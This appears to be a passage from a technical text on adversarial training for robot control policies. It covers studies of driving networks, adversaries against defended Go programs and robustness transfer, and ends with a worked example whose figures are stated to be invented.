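A follow-up tested 456 models with newer techniques (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*). In one of its three tasks, networks learned to steer a car from images recorded in summer and winter. Most of the ordinary networks completed all 200 simulated summer and winter runs without leaving the road. No adversarially trained network could handle autumn or night. Autumn and night lay outside the small pixel changes used in training, but that explains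 only part of the poor driving, because networks trained against larger changes also drove badly in summer and winter.

The gesture task gave a more favourable result. The largest vision transformer reached 88.9% accuracy on new images after training with an improved adversarial method, and 85.9% after ordinary training. A smaller network was the best of those with ordinary training, at 94.1%. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness, though combining several techniques narrows the gap.

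### Defended Go programs

Board games allow a cleaner test of weak adversaries, because the rules define every permitted attack. Earlier work found an attack that beats KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, by capturing a large ring-shaped group of its stones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied defences for KataGo. They froze each defended program and trained new adversaries against it. The table gives search in visits, the number of search steps the program takes before each move.

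| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Program's search | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| practice from attack positions, 2023 version | 91% | 512 visits | 6% |
| practice from attack positions, 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 visits | not stated in the comparison |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 visits | under 5% |
| the same nine rounds, another adversary | 42% | 65,536 visits | 26% |
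| a vision transformer network | 78% | 65,536 visits | not stated in the comparison |

After the nine rounds, the program reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds when it could search enough, so testing it only against them would have made the defence look successful. More search also helped against some new attacks. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096.

The attacks worked because training had not found them, even though they used only legal moves, which the training game already allowed. Three of the intermediate programs had seemed hard to beat, but the final adversary beat them, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had been stuck in local minima. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

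A Go adversary can query the program's network and plan against it, whereas a wrong mass value is not chosen to exploit the policy. The win rates therefore don't predict how often a robot will fail outdoors. They do matter for a claim that a policy withstands every disturbance in a set, because beating all the adversaries from training is weak evidence for that claim. Testers can also borrow from the method by starting some new adversaries from earlier successful attacks and others from random weights.

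### Evidence of transfer

Adversarial training has sometimes worked well on perturbations not used in training. In *Taming the Adversary*, a controller trained against disturbing forces also coped with changed masses. This was clearest on the double pendulum, where it had the lowest cost of all the methods compared in 8 of 9 combinations of changed masses. It also did best on the double pendulum under a force larger than any allowed in training. Its advantage was smaller on the single pendulum, where a fall did not end the episode.

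Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, report that their method outperforms earlier robust methods on dynamics outside the training range. It combines an adversary that steers individual trajectories with a collection of simulated models, and trains more often on the models where the current policy performs worst. The collection may broaden coverage while the adversary strengthens the attacks, so we cannot tell from an overall gain which of the two mattered.

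*HyperSim* (2026) tested policies on real robots by having a person abruptly change the state of the target object while the robot was handling it. Policies trained with adversarial trajectories succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 25% for the policy trained without them. If each rate comes from 20 attempts, that is 12 successes against 5. The adversarial training data already included dynamic changes, so the result is stronger evidence of transfer from simulation to reality than of transfer to a new type of perturbation.

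*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) showed that a learned adversary could destabilise a leading four-legged walking policy on flat ground by making small changes to the policy's observations. A test on rough terrain alone could have missed this weakness. The paper then used such attacks to make controllers more robust and validated the approach on a real robot.

Transfer to a new type of error is easier to explain when that error calls for the same response as the errors used in training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) gives an example from outside control, with tool-using language-model agents. Training on other perturbations closed about 27% of the performance gap caused by runtime errors that were absent from training. The paper attributes this to more persistent retrying, since the share of failures in which the agent omitted a necessary call fell from 47.0% to 34.2%.

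### From raw returns to a verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. A designer trains five walking robots with each of three methods, using equal compute, and requires a return of at least 60 in every test. Each cell lists the returns for seeds 1 to 5. If a test has several conditions or adversaries, the cell lists each seed's lowest return.

| Test | Force adversary | Ordinary training | Randomised mass and friction |
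|---|---|---|---|
| nominal model | 92, 90, 91, 93, 90 | 98, 97, 99, 96, 98 | 94, 93, 95, 94, 92 |
| own training adversary | 82, 80, 84, 81, 79 | none | none |
| fresh force adversaries | 76, 74, 78, 38, 73 | 21, 15, 30, 18, 24 | 55, 49, 58, 52, 47 |
| mass or friction changed | 74, 72, 75, 66, 71 | 48, 41, 55, 44, 50 | 80, 78, 82, 79, 77 |
| mass and friction changed | 66, 63, 68, 52, 64 | 12, 9, 20, 11, 15 | 76, 73, 78, 74, 72 |
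| motor delay of two steps | 22, 19, 25, 20, 18 | 35, 31, 38, 33, 30 | 28, 24, 30, 27, 23 |

The force-trained robot from seed 4 earns a return of 81 against its own adversary but only 38 against fresh ones. When the designer continues its training unchanged, its return against fresh adversaries is still only 39. When the designer instead trains it against the fresh adversaries, its return against another new set rises to 71, so its original adversary was weak.

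The other four force-trained robots hold up well against fresh force adversaries but still fail under the delay, so this failure needs a different explanation. Longer training does not help them, but retraining them with the delay added to the simulator raises their lowest return under delay to 64. The delay was therefore outside the set of perturbations they were trained on.

Against forces, the adversarially trained robots have a higher median return than the robots trained with randomisation (74 compared with 52), but their lowest return is worse (38 compared with 47). They also cope with wrong masses and friction much better than ordinary robots do, so their robustness transfers to changes they were not trained on. The robots trained with randomisation handle those changes better still, with the same amount of training.

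If strong pushes are likely and the motors have no delay, the best candidate is seed 3 of the original force-trained robots. It was selected using these results, so the designer should test it again with new adversaries and new combinations of mass and friction. If the motors may lag by two steps, none of the original 15 robots is acceptable.
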